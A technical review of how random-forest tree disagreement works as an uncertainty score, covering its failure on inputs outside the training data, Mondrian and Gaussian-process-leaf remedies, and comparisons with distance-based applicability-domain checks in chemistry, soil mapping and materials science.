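Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, demonstrated the disappearing variance on a toy problem, after finding the same effect in neural networks. Kirsch trained ten forests at each of seven sizes, from 1 to 64 trees, on four noisy points from a sine curve. Every tree was at most three levels deep. The disagreement between the ten forests fell steadily as the number of trees in each increased, including in the gaps between the points. All the forests were trained on the same four points, so the fall did not come from more information about the curve.

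The individual trees still disagree. Kirsch shows that the mutual information over all the trees in all the forests equals the disagreement between the forests plus the average disagreement within them. As the forests grow, the disagreement shifts from between forests to within them. A system can still measure it there if it stores the individual trees' predictions, but not if it stores only each forest's average.

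A hospital can't collect hundreds of new training sets, but it can imitate them by resampling its records and growing a whole forest on each resample. As trees are added to each forest, the variance between forests levels off near rs² instead of falling to zero. This method takes a lot of computation. Rhodes and colleagues cite Coulston and colleagues, who trained thousands of forests this way and got well-calibrated intervals. Wager and colleagues describe a version by Sexton and Laake that needs less computation. It uses forests of only about ten trees, then subtracts the excess variance caused by their small size (0.0028 in the table).

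Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026; a different Wager) also used resampling in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*. They placed random forests inside scikit-learn's bagging tool with its default settings, which give each forest its own resample of the data. Each tree therefore trained on a resample of a resample, containing about 47% of the original cases rather than the usual 63%. For one task, they grew 100 forests of 50 trees each to predict the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism.

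The spread between the forests was much too small to use as an error bar. Averaged over all confidence levels, the share of true values inside the intervals differed from the stated share by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for a Gaussian process and 4 for a neural network. The forests typically differed by about 45 kelvin, while the root-mean-square error was about 125 kelvin, so the spread accounted for only about 13% of the mean squared error. The rest would include measurement noise and any bias that the forests shared. Yet the forest spread was the best of the three at ranking errors, as discarding the predictions with the widest spread reduced the average error fastest. The test materials were a random 30% of the same data set, so this result concerns familiar inputs.

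### How the settings change the score

The number of trees affects only the precision of a disagreement score. If 75% of all possible trees grown from the training set would vote for admission, the vote share has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points in a forest of 100 trees and 1.4 points in a forest of 1,000. This difference matters near a threshold. Suppose a system abstains when the winning share is below 75%, and a patient's long-run share is 80%. A forest of 100 trees would abstain on this patient for about 9% of random seeds, while a forest of 1,000 would almost never do so. More trees don't reduce the hidden variance, since rs² doesn't depend on B.

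The other settings change r, s² or both, so the same patient can get a different score even in a forest with unlimited trees.

Offering fewer features at each split makes the trees less alike. O'Connell proves that if each split considers q of the p features, two trees have q²/p candidates in common on average. Wager and colleagues trained three forests on spam data with 57 features, considering 5, 19 or all 57 at each split. By O'Connell's formula, two trees in these forests would share an average of 0.4, 6.3 and 57 candidates per split, respectively. The forests had similar accuracies of 95.1%, 95.2% and 94.7%. The 57-feature forest had large standard errors, so its predictions might change considerably with more data. The 5-feature forest had standard errors nearly all below 0.1, but it was often less confident than the 19-feature forest about emails that both classified the same way.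 Wager and colleagues attribute this lower confidence to bias.

Their results on California house prices show that the trees can agree more while the forest's prediction becomes less stable. As the number of features per split rose from 1 to 8, individual trees varied less and became more correlated, and both changes reduce the spread between trees. But the variance of the forest's prediction was lowest at 4 features and then rose, because the increase in correlation outweighed the decrease in the variance of individual trees.

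Tree depth and leaf size affect the spread because each tree predicts the average outcome in a leaf. If the outcome is a coin flip, the prediction has a variance of 0.25 from a leaf with one patient and 0.0125 from a leaf with 20. Larger leaves therefore reduce the spread on noisy inputs. They also tend to share more cases across trees, which raises r. The drawback is bias, since a large leaf may group dissimilar patients, and every tree may do so in much the same way.

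Turning bagging off removes one source of variation between trees. If the trees can also use every feature at every split, they are identical, r is 1 and the spread is zero. If feature subsampling stays on, the trees differ only in their choice of splits. Without bagging, the forest also has no out-of-bag predictions, and the infinitesimal jackknife stops working. Every tree trains on exactly one copy of each case, so N_bi − 1 is always zero and the formula gives a variance of zero for every input.

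Training each tree on a smaller sample makes the trees less correlated, the opposite effect from turning bagging off. If each tree trains on a random 10% of the cases, any two trees have on average only 1% of all cases in common, compared with 40% under ordinary bagging. But each tree also has less data and draws coarser distinctions.

Extremely randomised trees, which Geurts and colleagues introduced in 2006, usually train without bagging. At each split, the algorithm draws a random cut-off for each candidate feature and keeps the best of these, rather than searching for the best possible cut-off. Trees that split on the same feature will still use different cut-offs, which lowers r. However, if the trees are fully grown, an input identical to a single training case lands in that case's leaf in every tree, so the vote is unanimous even if that case's outcome was due to chance. In a bagged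 forest, about 37% of the trees would not have trained on that case and could vote differently.

### Subsets of features and subsets of data

Smutz and Stavrou tested whether varying the features or the training data does more to expose errors. They used support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a single boundary, to distinguish malicious PDF files from harmless ones. An attack modified malicious files until a single SVM classified them as harmless, giving them an average probability of being malicious of only 8.9%. Smutz and Stavrou then trained ensembles of 100 SVMs, each on a random subset of either the 202 features or the training data. An ensemble flagged a file if the vote was split or clearly for malicious.

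The table shows results out of 100 files of each kind. In one version of the attack, the attacker knew which features the detector used, and in the other the attacker also knew the training data.

| What each machine received | Harmless files passed | Attacks flagged: features known | Attacks flagged: features and data known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of features | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% of features | 41 | 100 | 100 |
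| 10% of features | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% of features | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| 12.5% to 100% of the data | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When each machine was trained on a subset of the data, the ensemble missed every attack, whatever the size of the subsets. The machines probably learned much the same boundary from each subset, so an attack that fooled one fooled them all. When each machine used about 20 features, the machines relied on different evidence, and the attack changed some votes but not others. This feature-based ensemble flagged attacks only because its machines disagreed. In one case it rated 97 attacks as uncertain and passed 3 as harmless, and in the other it rated 92 as uncertain and passed 8. It recognised none as malicious in either case.

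The useful range was narrow. Increasing the subset from 10% to 12.5% of the features, or from about 20 features to 25, cut the number of flagged attacks from 99 to 5 in one version and from 92 to 1 in the other. The larger subset did slightly better on harmless files and equally well on unaltered malicious ones, so someone tuning the ensemble without examples of the attack could easily have chosen it.

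The experiment covers one set of PDF features and one kind of attack, designed to fool a single support vector machine rather than an ensemble. It doesn't show that bagging is useless in a random forest, because a small change in the data can alter a tree far more than it usually alters a support vector machine. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that their training data may not have been diverse enough for training on subsets to make a difference. They did not vary the number of features per split or the tree depth in their random forests, and they recommend both for future study.

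## How trees behave outside their training data

A tree's outermost leaves extend without limit. If a tree's highest split on a feature is at 9.5, one leaf covers everything above 9.5, and the tree makes the same prediction at 10 as at 1,000. Trees can therefore agree completely about an input that is nothing like their training data.

### Beyond the last split

In a simple example, the training data are 11 cases with a single feature, whose values are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The cases from 0 to 4 belong to class A and the rest to class B. A standard tree puts its cut-off halfway between the highest A and the lowest B in its bagged sample. The cut-off is 4.5 if the sample includes the cases at both 4 and 5, but it can move to 5 if the sample lacks the case at 5. For a new input of 4.8, about a quarter of the trees vote for A and the others for B. For an input of 1,000, nearly all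 the trees vote for B. The disagreement score is therefore practically zero for the input far outside the training data, though it is high near the class boundary in the middle of the data.

The same thing happens when trees predict a quantity. Suppose the outcome is twice the feature and runs from 0 to 20 in the training data. For any input of 10 or more, a fully grown tree predicts the largest outcome in its sample. The forest's prediction averages 19.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6 between the trees. These figures are the same for an input of 10, where the right answer is 20, and for an input of 1,000, where it is 2,000.

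Trees place their cut-offs between values that occur in the training data, so replacing an out-of-range value with the nearest training value never changes which leaf an input reaches. The forest's prediction therefore stays the same, as does every score computed from its leaves.

Kanazawa (2025), in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests*, calls trees "poor extrapolators by construction" and considers them ill-suited to measuring a lack of knowledge. Kanazawa's own forest is mainly meant to measure noise. Trees can still disagree more on some unfamiliar inputs, but only when at least two features point to different answers.

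### When features conflict

A random forest might be trained on hospital records in which every admitted patient was old and had a fast heart rate, and everyone who went home was young and had a slow one. A single split on either feature separates the two groups, so each tree splits on only one feature. If an 85-year-old then arrives with a heart rate of 55, trees that split on age predict admission, and trees that split on heart rate predict that the patient will go home. The vote is about even if feature subsampling gives each tree only one of the two features.

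A small change to the training data can remove the disagreement. Suppose the records also include a few young patients with a fast heart rate who went home. Age now separates the groups better than heart rate does, so trees that can use either feature will split on age and vote unanimously to admit an old patient with a slow heart rate, even though the training data still contain no such patient.

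Even when the trees use different features, the disagreement score depends on how many trees use the feature with the unusual value. If ten features carry the same information and each tree picks one at random, an input that is unusual on one feature changes only about 10% of the votes. A more extreme value has the same effect as long as it stays on the same side of the cut-offs.

### Which unfamiliar inputs raise the score

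When a value falls outside the training range, the forest scores the input as if it had the nearest value seen in training. A healthy six-year-old can have a resting heart rate of 105. If the youngest patient in the training data was 18, the forest scores the child exactly as it would an 18-year-old with that heart rate. The trees may well agree that the child needs admission.

A new combination of familiar values raises the disagreement score if the values point to different answers. A patient over 80 with a heart rate over 150 may be unlike anyone in the training data, but both values suggest admission, so the trees are likely to agree, and they may be right.

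How much the trees disagree about a new class depends largely on how it resembles the known ones. A sample of DGONC, the rare tumour type missing from the older Heidelberg classifier, might look like one known class at some methylation sites and like another at others. Trees that test different sites would then vote for different classes. If the sample looked like a single known class at nearly all the tested sites, the forest would assign it to that class with high confidence.

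A change that the features do not record, such as the heart-slowing drug, has no effect on the score at all.

### Sparse data and gaps

Disagreement tends to rise where training data are sparse. Wager and colleagues grew 200 bagged forests of 100 trees each to predict the magnetisation of materials, and the spread between the forests was larger in regions with less data. Bagging is one reason, because when only two or three cases lie near an input, leaving one out of a tree's sample can change that tree's prediction considerably.

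Standard trees tend to agree about inputs that fall in a complete gap in the training data. If the cases of class A lie between 0 and 10 and those of class B between 20 and 30, standard trees split halfway across the gap. Nearly all of them then have a cut-off close to 15, so they agree about an input of 13 although no training case is near it. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, instead place each cut-off at random between the two neighbouring training values. About 30% of the trees then vote for B at 13, and the vote is even at 15. The variance of the prediction therefore grows with distance from the observed data. This works inside a gap but not beyond 30, where there is still no cut-off.

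Kim and Choi (2022), in *On Uncertainty Estimation by Tree-based Surrogate Models in Sequential Model-based Optimization*, also blame fixed cut-offs and find a second problem in bagging. A tree whose sample leaves out a training case may predict badly there, so the trees can disagree where the answer is already known. They combine random cut-offs with larger samples, making four times as many draws as there are training cases. With five training cases, an ordinary bagged sample contains 3.4 different cases on average, while a sample of 20 draws contains 4.9. On five noisy points from a sine curve, their forest had a small variance near the points and a large one in unexplored regions. Its cut-offs also stay within the range of the data, so its output doesn't depend on how far beyond that range an input lies.

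### A test in unobserved regions

*Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2016) tested forests on inputs from regions without training data. The task was to predict the result of a slow calculation from two features. In the intended application, a program uses the forest's prediction if its uncertainty is low enough and otherwise defers by running the calculation.

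The experiment used a standard random forest and a set of extremely randomised trees, both with 25 trees and at least five cases per leaf. The disagreement score was the variance between the trees' predictions. One of the two groups of test inputs was more like the training data than the other.

The standard forest's variance stayed quite low even where it had no training data, so the program would have accepted predictions that it should have recalculated. The extremely randomised trees were less overconfident, as their varied cut-offs would suggest, but their variance rose and fell unevenly. All the methods had similar prediction errors, but they differed in how well they flagged unreliable predictions. The published curves show typical single runs on one small problem, so they illustrate the failure but don't measure how often it happens.

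### Mondrian forests

As a remedy, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues propose the Mondrian forest, which treats the empty space around the training data differently from the space the data occupy. At each node, the tree splits only inside the smallest box that encloses the training cases there.

Balog (2015) explains in *The Mondrian Process in Machine Learning* how the splits arise. Each box has a random waiting time before its first cut, and the average wait is 1 divided by the sum of the box's side lengths. The process then picks a feature with probability proportional to the length of the box's side along that feature, and picks a cut-off uniformly at random along that side. Each of the two pieces becomes a new box with its own waiting time.

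A new input may lie outside the box at some node. A cut could then fall in the empty space between the input and the data, in which case the input branches off from the tree. By the mathematics of waiting times that Balog sets out, the chance of this at a given node is

P(branch off) = 1 − exp(−dt)

where d is the distance from the box, added up over the features, and t is the waiting time at that node. For training values from 0 to 10, the average waiting time at the root is 0.1. With that waiting time, an input of 11 has about a 10% chance of branching off at the root. The chance is 63% at 20 and practically 100% at 1,000. An input that passes the root can still branch off lower down.

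Each node also has its own probability distribution for the outcome, centred near that of the node above. An input just outside the data usually branches off near the bottom of the tree, so its prediction resembles those of its neighbours. An input of 1,000 branches off at the root, and its prediction returns towards the prior, a wide distribution around the overall average. In the two-feature test, the variance was low near the training data and rose smoothly with distance from them.

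However, most of this extra variance is within the trees rather than between them. At 1,000, nearly every tree predicts roughly the same overall average with the same wide margin. A hospital that switched to a Mondrian forest but kept using the variance between trees as its score would still fail to flag the input. It would have to use the total variance instead.

Mondrian forests can also respond to new combinations of familiar feature values. Suppose one group of training cases has values from 0 to 2 on both of two features, and another has values from 8 to 10 on both. The input (9, 1) lies inside the box at the root. If the first split is at 5 on the first feature, the input goes to a node where every training case has a value of at least 8 on the second feature, so it is 7 units outside that node's box. If that node has its average waiting time, 0.25, the input has an 83% chance of branching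 off there.

In Kim and Choi's sine-curve example, the Mondrian forest's variance did not track distance from the data well, which they attribute to bagging. But Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' algorithm grows every tree on the full training set, so the criticism may not apply to it.

#### Flight delays and optimisation

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also predicted flight delays from eight features, such as the aircraft's age and the departure time. They trained on the earliest flights in the data and tested on the next 100,000, with 10 trees per forest. The table shows how many of the actual delays fell inside intervals that should have contained 90% of them.

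| Training flights | Standard forest | Extremely randomised trees | Mondrian forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 83% | 72% | 90% |
| 2 million | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| 5 million | 80% | 72% | 83% |

The comparison favours the Mondrian forest because its intervals include noise in the outcome, while the other two methods' intervals use only the variance between trees. This may be why the extremely randomised trees did worst here despite beating the standard forest in the two-feature test.

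The bottom row also shows a limit of Mondrian forests. The pattern of delays changed over time, and all three methods had larger errors on this split. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues shuffled the flights so that the training and test sets had the same mixture of dates, the errors fell from 38–40 to 31–34. The Mondrian forest's intervals were too narrow on the unshuffled flights, probably because the relationship between the features and the delays had changed. Branching off depends only on the features, so it can't detect such a change.

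Low variance far from the data causes a different problem in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a system that is expensive to test. At each step, the search favours settings with a high predicted result or high uncertainty. If a forest has low variance in unexplored regions, the search is unlikely to test them unless their predicted results are high. SMAC, an optimisation program that uses a standard forest, chooses half of its trials at random, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suspect it does so because the forest's variance can fall to zero.

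A search using a Mondrian forest did better than the published results for SMAC on three of four problems, and both found the best setting on the fourth. On a two-feature function with a maximum of −0.398, the Mondrian search reached −0.400 on average after 200 trials, and SMAC reached −0.655. On a six-feature function with a maximum of 3.322, the Mondrian search reached 3.247 and SMAC reached 2.977. The two programs also chose the next trial by different rules, so the better variance estimates may account for only part of the difference.

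#### The price of the remedy

A Mondrian tree's splits don't depend on the outcomes, so the tree may split repeatedly on an irrelevant feature, which makes its predictions less accurate. In the flight test with 700,000 training flights, the root-mean-square error was 26.6 for the Mondrian forest and 24.1 for the standard one. Irrelevant features can also cause false alarms, because the distance d counts every feature equally. Removing these features beforehand helps with both problems. Units also matter because a feature with a wide range gets more splits, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues rescale all features to run from 0 to 1.

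A Mondrian forest still can't continue a trend beyond its training data. If the outcome is always twice the input and the training inputs stop well short of 1,000, the forest will be unsure about an input of 1,000, but it won't predict 2,000.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

Haas and Hüllermeier, whose results on disagreement were opposite for the wine and breast-cancer data, ran the same test with ensembles of boosted trees on 23 data sets in all. They repeated it with ensembles of small neural networks. Each data set had ordered classes, such as quality ratings, and the unfamiliar inputs were always songs from the unrelated data set. The table gives the average AUROC of the three entropy scores over the 23 data sets, and the number of data sets on which each score was best.

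| Score | Boosted trees: average AUROC | Best on | Neural networks: average AUROC | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.72 | 16 | 0.74 | 23 |
| Total entropy | 0.60 | 3 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Average member uncertainty | 0.58 | 4 | 0.06 | 0 |

Disagreement, measured by mutual information, was always the best of the three scores for neural networks but not for trees. This is because the other two scores worked far worse for the networks than for trees, while the average AUROC of mutual information was almost the same for both.

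Haas and Hüllermeier attribute this to how each model behaves far from its training data. A neural network extrapolates the trends it has learned, so its probabilities become extreme. The AUROC of 0.06 means that the networks were nearly always more confident about the songs than about familiar inputs, so only disagreement between networks could signal that the songs were unfamiliar. A tree instead assigns a song to an existing leaf. If that leaf contains a mixture of classes, the tree's own probabilities indicate uncertainty, even when all the trees agree.

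The leaf geometry may also explain why the trees' results varied so much. Many of the songs' values probably lay far outside the training ranges. If so, the trees treated each song as a combination of the most extreme values in the training data, and whether they disagreed would depend almost entirely on that data rather than the songs. Neither the tree ensembles nor the network ensembles were reliable. Mutual information had an AUROC below 0.5 on three data sets for the trees and on five for the networks, with a low of 0.17 for networks trained on thyroid cases.

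### Leaves that continue a trend

Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, change what a leaf predicts. They send each input through a single tree many times, with slightly different splits each time. The variance between these passes is similar to the disagreement between trees in a forest, and it has a fixed upper limit if each leaf predicts a constant. They therefore fit a Gaussian process in every leaf. This model can follow a trend in the data, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases, up to a limit.

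The Gaussian process takes over gradually as an input moves away from the leaf's training cases. Its weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − τ)/T))

Here d is the distance from the centre of the leaf's cases, adjusted for how widely they spread in each direction. τ is a threshold, and T controls how sharply the weight changes. With τ = 5 and T = 1, the weight is 0.12 at a distance of 3 and 0.95 at a distance of 8. The constant prediction gets the remaining weight. By default, Andonovikj and colleagues set τ so that 99% of the training cases lie within it.

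Andonovikj and colleagues tested the new tree on an outcome that was a weighted sum of three features plus a little noise. The features ranged from 0 to 1 in training, so the outcome could hardly exceed 6. In the hardest test they ranged from 1.3 to 2, and the average outcome was 9.9, which is higher than a tree with constant leaves can predict. The new tree had a much lower error, and its average uncertainty rose steadily from familiar inputs to the most distant ones. But a straight-line trend is an easy case, and the researchers advise caution about extrapolating without a good reason to assume a particular trend.

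On 20 ordinary regression data sets, the new tree had a lower error than the constant-leaf version on 14, tied on one and did worse on five. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Andonovikj and colleagues tried two types of Gaussian process for each test and kept the one with the lower error on the test data.

The method also takes more computation, since the amount needed to fit a leaf grows with the cube of the number of cases in it. Small leaves need less, but with few cases and many features the estimate of the cases' spread becomes unreliable, and the threshold may then be too high or too low.

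## Disagreement compared with distance from the training data

Trees can agree about an input far outside their training data, so low disagreement doesn't mean that the input is familiar. Measuring the input's distance from the training data is a more direct check. Chemists have tested both methods because they often need predictions for molecules unlike any in their data. They call the region where a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain.

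### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour check finds the training case most like the new input and measures the distance between the two. Features come in different units, so the program first divides each one by its standard deviation. If that is 20 years for age and 15 beats per minute for heart rate, the distance between two patients is

d = √((age difference / 20)² + (heart-rate difference / 15)²)

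The program can set the threshold from the training data. It measures the distance from each training patient to the nearest other one and finds the value that 95% of these distances stay below. If that value is 0.3, the program flags any new patient who is more than 0.3 from the nearest training patient. It will also flag about 5% of familiar patients.

The table compares this check with the disagreement score 1 − A for three new patients and a forest of 300 trees.

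| New patient | Nearest training patient | Distance | Votes for admission | 1 − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 6, heart rate 105 | Aged 18, heart rate 105 | 0.60 | 300 | 0 |
| Aged 61, heart rate 99 | Aged 60, heart rate 99 | 0.05 | 156 | 0.96 |
| Aged 85, heart rate 155 | Aged 84, heart rate 125 | 2.0 | 300 | 0 |

The trees agree about the six-year-old because each one treats the child as an 18-year-old, but the child's distance from the training data is twice the threshold. The 61-year-old closely resembles a patient in the records, so the distance check doesn't flag them, but similar patients had mixed outcomes and the trees are almost evenly split.

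An input can be far from the training data and still be easy to predict. For example, the distance check flags an 85-year-old patient who combines familiar values in a new way, although the trees are probably right about this patient.

Distance from the training data can also reveal a new class, but only if the class's measurements are unusual. Neither distance nor disagreement can detect a change that the features don't record, such as a drug that slows the heart.

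Many programs average the distances to the five nearest neighbours instead of using only the nearest one, so that a single mistyped record doesn't make a strange input look familiar.

Chemists often compare molecules by similarity instead of distance. They describe each molecule by a fingerprint, which lists the small chemical structures it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of structures they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 structures, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

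### Ranking errors among similar molecules

Studies that compare tree disagreement with distance from the training data often mix two questions: whether the predictions with the worst scores are the most likely to be wrong, and whether the scores detect inputs from a different source. Researchers who choose test cases at random from the same data as the training cases can answer only the first question.

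In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) tested how well scores rank errors. They used ten data sets of 186 to 7,747 molecules, with tasks such as predicting whether a substance causes mutations. For most data sets, they randomly divided the molecules into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four.

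They ranked the molecules from the surest prediction of one class to the surest prediction of the other. Their main measure was the chance that a random molecule from the first class ranks above a random molecule from the second. Even a useless confidence score can get well above 0.5, because the predicted classes alone put many of the molecules in the right order. The table shows four of the 11 scores they tested with random forests. The averages come from their results for the individual data sets.

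| Score | Average AUC | Average rank among 11 scores | Data sets where it beat a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest averaged class probability | 0.85 | 1.95 | 10 |
| Standard deviation between trees | 0.84 | 3.45 | 8 |
| Angle-based distance to five nearest molecules | 0.80 | 6.10 | 5 |
| Ordinary distance to five nearest molecules | 0.80 | 6.50 | 4 |

The forest's own scores did better than the distances, and Klingspohn and colleagues found the same with five other kinds of classifier. They had expected this, because a molecule near the boundary between two classes is hard to classify even if the training set contains many similar ones. Disagreement between trees did slightly worse than the averaged class probability, which is consistent with Hofman and colleagues' advice to use total uncertainty when deciding whether to abstain.

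In *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure*, Cordero Solano, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference. They built a random forest from measurements of 856 chemicals at wastewater treatment plants in Australia, Sweden and Switzerland to predict what fraction of a chemical passes through a plant. Its root-mean-square error was 0.67 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 4.7.

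Keeping only the 25% of chemicals most similar to a training chemical reduced the error to 0.60 (a factor of 4.0). Keeping the 25% on which the trees agreed most reduced it to below 0.5 (a factor of 3.2). Using the average similarity to five training chemicals worked better than using one, but getting the error below 0.60 still required discarding 70% of the predictions.

The forest's confidence was also useful for deciding which chemicals to test in a laboratory. Cordero Solano and colleagues applied the model to more than 14,000 chemicals registered in the European Union. For half of them, it predicted that treatment would remove at least 80% of the chemical, but 88% of these favourable predictions had low confidence. They suggest testing the chemicals with such predictions first, since some may pass through treatment plants.

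Several scores can also be combined. In 2012, Sheridan proposed grouping predictions by three measures at once. This becomes impractical with more measures, because five levels of each give 125 groups for three measures but 78,125 for seven. *Using random forest to model the domain applicability of another random forest*, published in 2013 by the same laboratory, describes a second forest that predicts the size of the first one's errors and can use all seven measures without such groups.

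In tests on ten data sets, *Using random forest to model the domain applicability of another random forest* (2013) found that two of the seven measures, the standard deviation of the trees' predictions and the predicted value, were enough for a useful error model. The predicted value can help when some outcomes are easier to predict than others. In the wastewater study, the forest's predictions had higher confidence for chemicals predicted to pass through. Leaving out similarity also saves time, because comparing every new molecule with the whole training set can be the slowest step.

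Random splits favour tree disagreement over distance in these comparisons. They usually leave each test molecule with close relatives in the training set, so few test molecules are unfamiliar enough for a distance check to flag. Sheridan (2013) found that the usual ways of choosing test compounds can overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy on future molecules, and that training on older compounds and testing on newer ones gave a more realistic estimate.

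### Molecules unlike the training set

The most direct comparison on unfamiliar molecules is *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2019). It began with the finding that the variance of an ensemble's melting point predictions failed to identify large errors, despite plenty of training data. For most molecules, the variance rose as similarity to the training set fell, but the variance fell again for molecules with almost no similarity to the training set.

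A likely reason, at least for tree ensembles that use fingerprints, is that such a molecule lacks nearly all the structures that the trees test for, so it takes the "absent" branch at nearly every test. The trees can agree because their tests don't distinguish it from other molecules that lack these structures.

The researchers then compared the variance of random forests with a new similarity score, which takes all the training molecules into account instead of only the nearest ones. They used four data sets on other molecular properties and made sure that a small fraction of the test molecules were unlike the training set. The similarity score was significantly better at identifying unreliable predictions for these unfamiliar molecules. For the others, the forest's variance was slightly but consistently better.

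This result explains much of the apparent conflict among chemistry results. Disagreement works well among familiar molecules, which make up nearly all of a random test set, and can fail on the few that are very different from the training data.

Two studies of drug candidates show how inaccurate predictions can become for unfamiliar molecules. Both tested models on molecules whose scaffolds, or core structures, were absent from the training set.

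*An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* predicts how strongly compounds block an enzyme involved in blood clotting. It measures accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.60 for the 962 of 1,038 test compounds that passed a nearest-neighbour similarity check, and about zero for the 76 that failed. Across all test compounds, R² rose from 0.26 for the quarter least similar to the training data to 0.75 for the most similar quarter.

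*ERβ-Score* predicts which compounds act on an oestrogen receptor. It counts a compound as inside the model's domain if the compound's average similarity to its five nearest training compounds meets a threshold that 95% of the training compounds pass. The chance that the model ranked a random active compound above a random inactive one was 0.87 for the 316 test compounds inside the domain and 0.41 for the 23 outside, though the estimate for the smaller group is rough.

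In both studies, about 93% of the test compounds passed the similarity check even though their scaffolds were new. A split designed to make inputs unfamiliar may therefore produce few inputs that are far from the training data. Neither comparison included disagreement between trees, so the results don't show whether this disagreement would have caught the same failures.

### Maps of places without measurements

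Map-makers face a similar problem when they measure something at some sites and use a model to predict it everywhere else. For example, a random forest might predict soil acidity from rainfall, temperature and altitude. If all the measured sites are in lowlands, the map will still show a value for every mountain.

*Predicting into unknown space?* (2020) proposes marking the area where the model's usual error estimate applies. For each location, the method calculates a dissimilarity index, which is the distance to the nearest training site divided by the average distance between training sites. Distance is measured in the model's features, not in kilometres, so a site on another continent can be close if it has the same rainfall, temperature and altitude. The features are weighted by their importance in the model.

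In simulations, the researchers set the threshold at a value that 95% of the training sites fell below. Inside the resulting area, the prediction error was similar to the model's error in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data as a test. They conclude that the cross-validation error does not apply outside this area.

Clustered sites require a stricter test than a random split. If researchers took ten samples from each of 30 fields, a random split would usually leave samples from the same field in both the training and test data. The model would appear accurate because it was tested only a few metres from its training samples. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas, and in the simulations the error inside the marked area then matched the cross-validation error for clustered sites too. A hospital with several records per patient has the same problem and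 should measure the distance from each record to the nearest record of a different patient.

R Project's *cast04 AOA tutorial* applies the method to a random forest trained on 20 locations with six features. The method also works with other models that provide feature importances. With only 20 locations, the 95% threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two most isolated sites, so another sample could give a very different map.

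Weighting the features helps when there are many of them, because one extreme value barely changes an unweighted distance. In a data set with 100 unrelated features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary cases drawn at random are about 14.1 apart, give or take 1. If one of them has a single value five standard deviations from the average, the distance rises only to about 15.0, which is still within the normal range. With just two features, the same value would increase the distance from about 2 to 5.3.

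But the weights come from the training data and can be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. If every patient in the training data is between 30 and 40, age may hardly affect the forest's predictions. A six-year-old's age would then add almost nothing to the weighted distance. Checking whether each feature falls within its training range is a simple safeguard.

### Materials with a missing element

Materials scientists often use an ensemble's spread as an error bar, which requires the right scale as well as the right ranking. According to Wager and colleagues, Palmer and colleagues showed in 2022 that the raw spread of models trained on resampled data often has the wrong scale and becomes much more useful after calibration. The simplest calibration multiplies every spread by the same number. In Wager and colleagues' test on Curie temperatures, multiplying the spread between forests by about 2.8 would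 bring it into line with the forests' typical error.

Multiplying the spread of the ensemble members' predictions by a constant doesn't change how inputs rank, so this calibration can't help a system choose which inputs to reject. If all the members make the same prediction for an unfamiliar material, the spread is zero before and after calibration.

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, tested calibration on materials containing an element absent from the models' training data. They excluded all materials with fluorine in one experiment and all those with iron in another. The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and band gap, which affects how well a material conducts electricity.

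Leaving fluorine out of the training data increased error far more than leaving out iron. For a neural network predicting formation energy, the average error rose from 0.036 to 1.091 electronvolts per atom on materials with fluorine, but only from 0.037 to 0.064 on materials with iron. Knowing that a material contained a new element was therefore not enough to tell whether the prediction would be poor.

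Dale and colleagues calibrated the uncertainties on familiar materials and then applied the same correction to unfamiliar ones. The correction sometimes helped and sometimes made the uncertainties worse. For random forests and boosted trees, a neural network that learned the correction generally worked better than a simple scaling factor, on both familiar and unfamiliar materials.

They also tested active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that researchers should label and add to the training data. The program chose materials with the missing element, starting with those on which a committee of models disagreed most. For predicting formation energy, choosing at random worked at least as well with both random forests and boosted trees, whichever element was missing. For the band gap, choosing by disagreement did better on average for materials with iron once the program had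 added 20% of the available examples, but it gave no advantage for materials with fluorine.

These results provide little evidence about detection, because every material the program could choose was already unfamiliar. A score might separate such materials from the training data and still not identify the most useful ones to label. The committee's disagreement also differs from the spread between the trees of one forest. Dale and colleagues found that the models' own uncertainty estimates were better calibrated. They suggest that measures based on the input features may be more informative, which would favor distance checks.

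### Similarity by shared leaves

A forest provides its own measure of similarity, called proximity, which in its simplest form is the fraction of trees in which two cases reach the same leaf. Using proximity avoids having to choose units and weights for the features, because the trees split mainly on features that help predict the outcome.

Rhodes and colleagues use a version called RF-GAP, which also reflects how much each training case contributes to a prediction. For a new input, the proximity to training case j is

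w_j = (1/B) Σ c_j(t) / M(t)

The sum runs over the trees in which the input and case j share a leaf. B is the number of trees, c_j(t) is the number of copies of case j in tree t's sample, and M(t) is the total number of cases in that leaf, counting copies. If two of the four cases in a leaf are copies of the same patient, that tree gives the patient a weight of 0.5. The forest's prediction is the average of the training outcomes, weighted by w_j.

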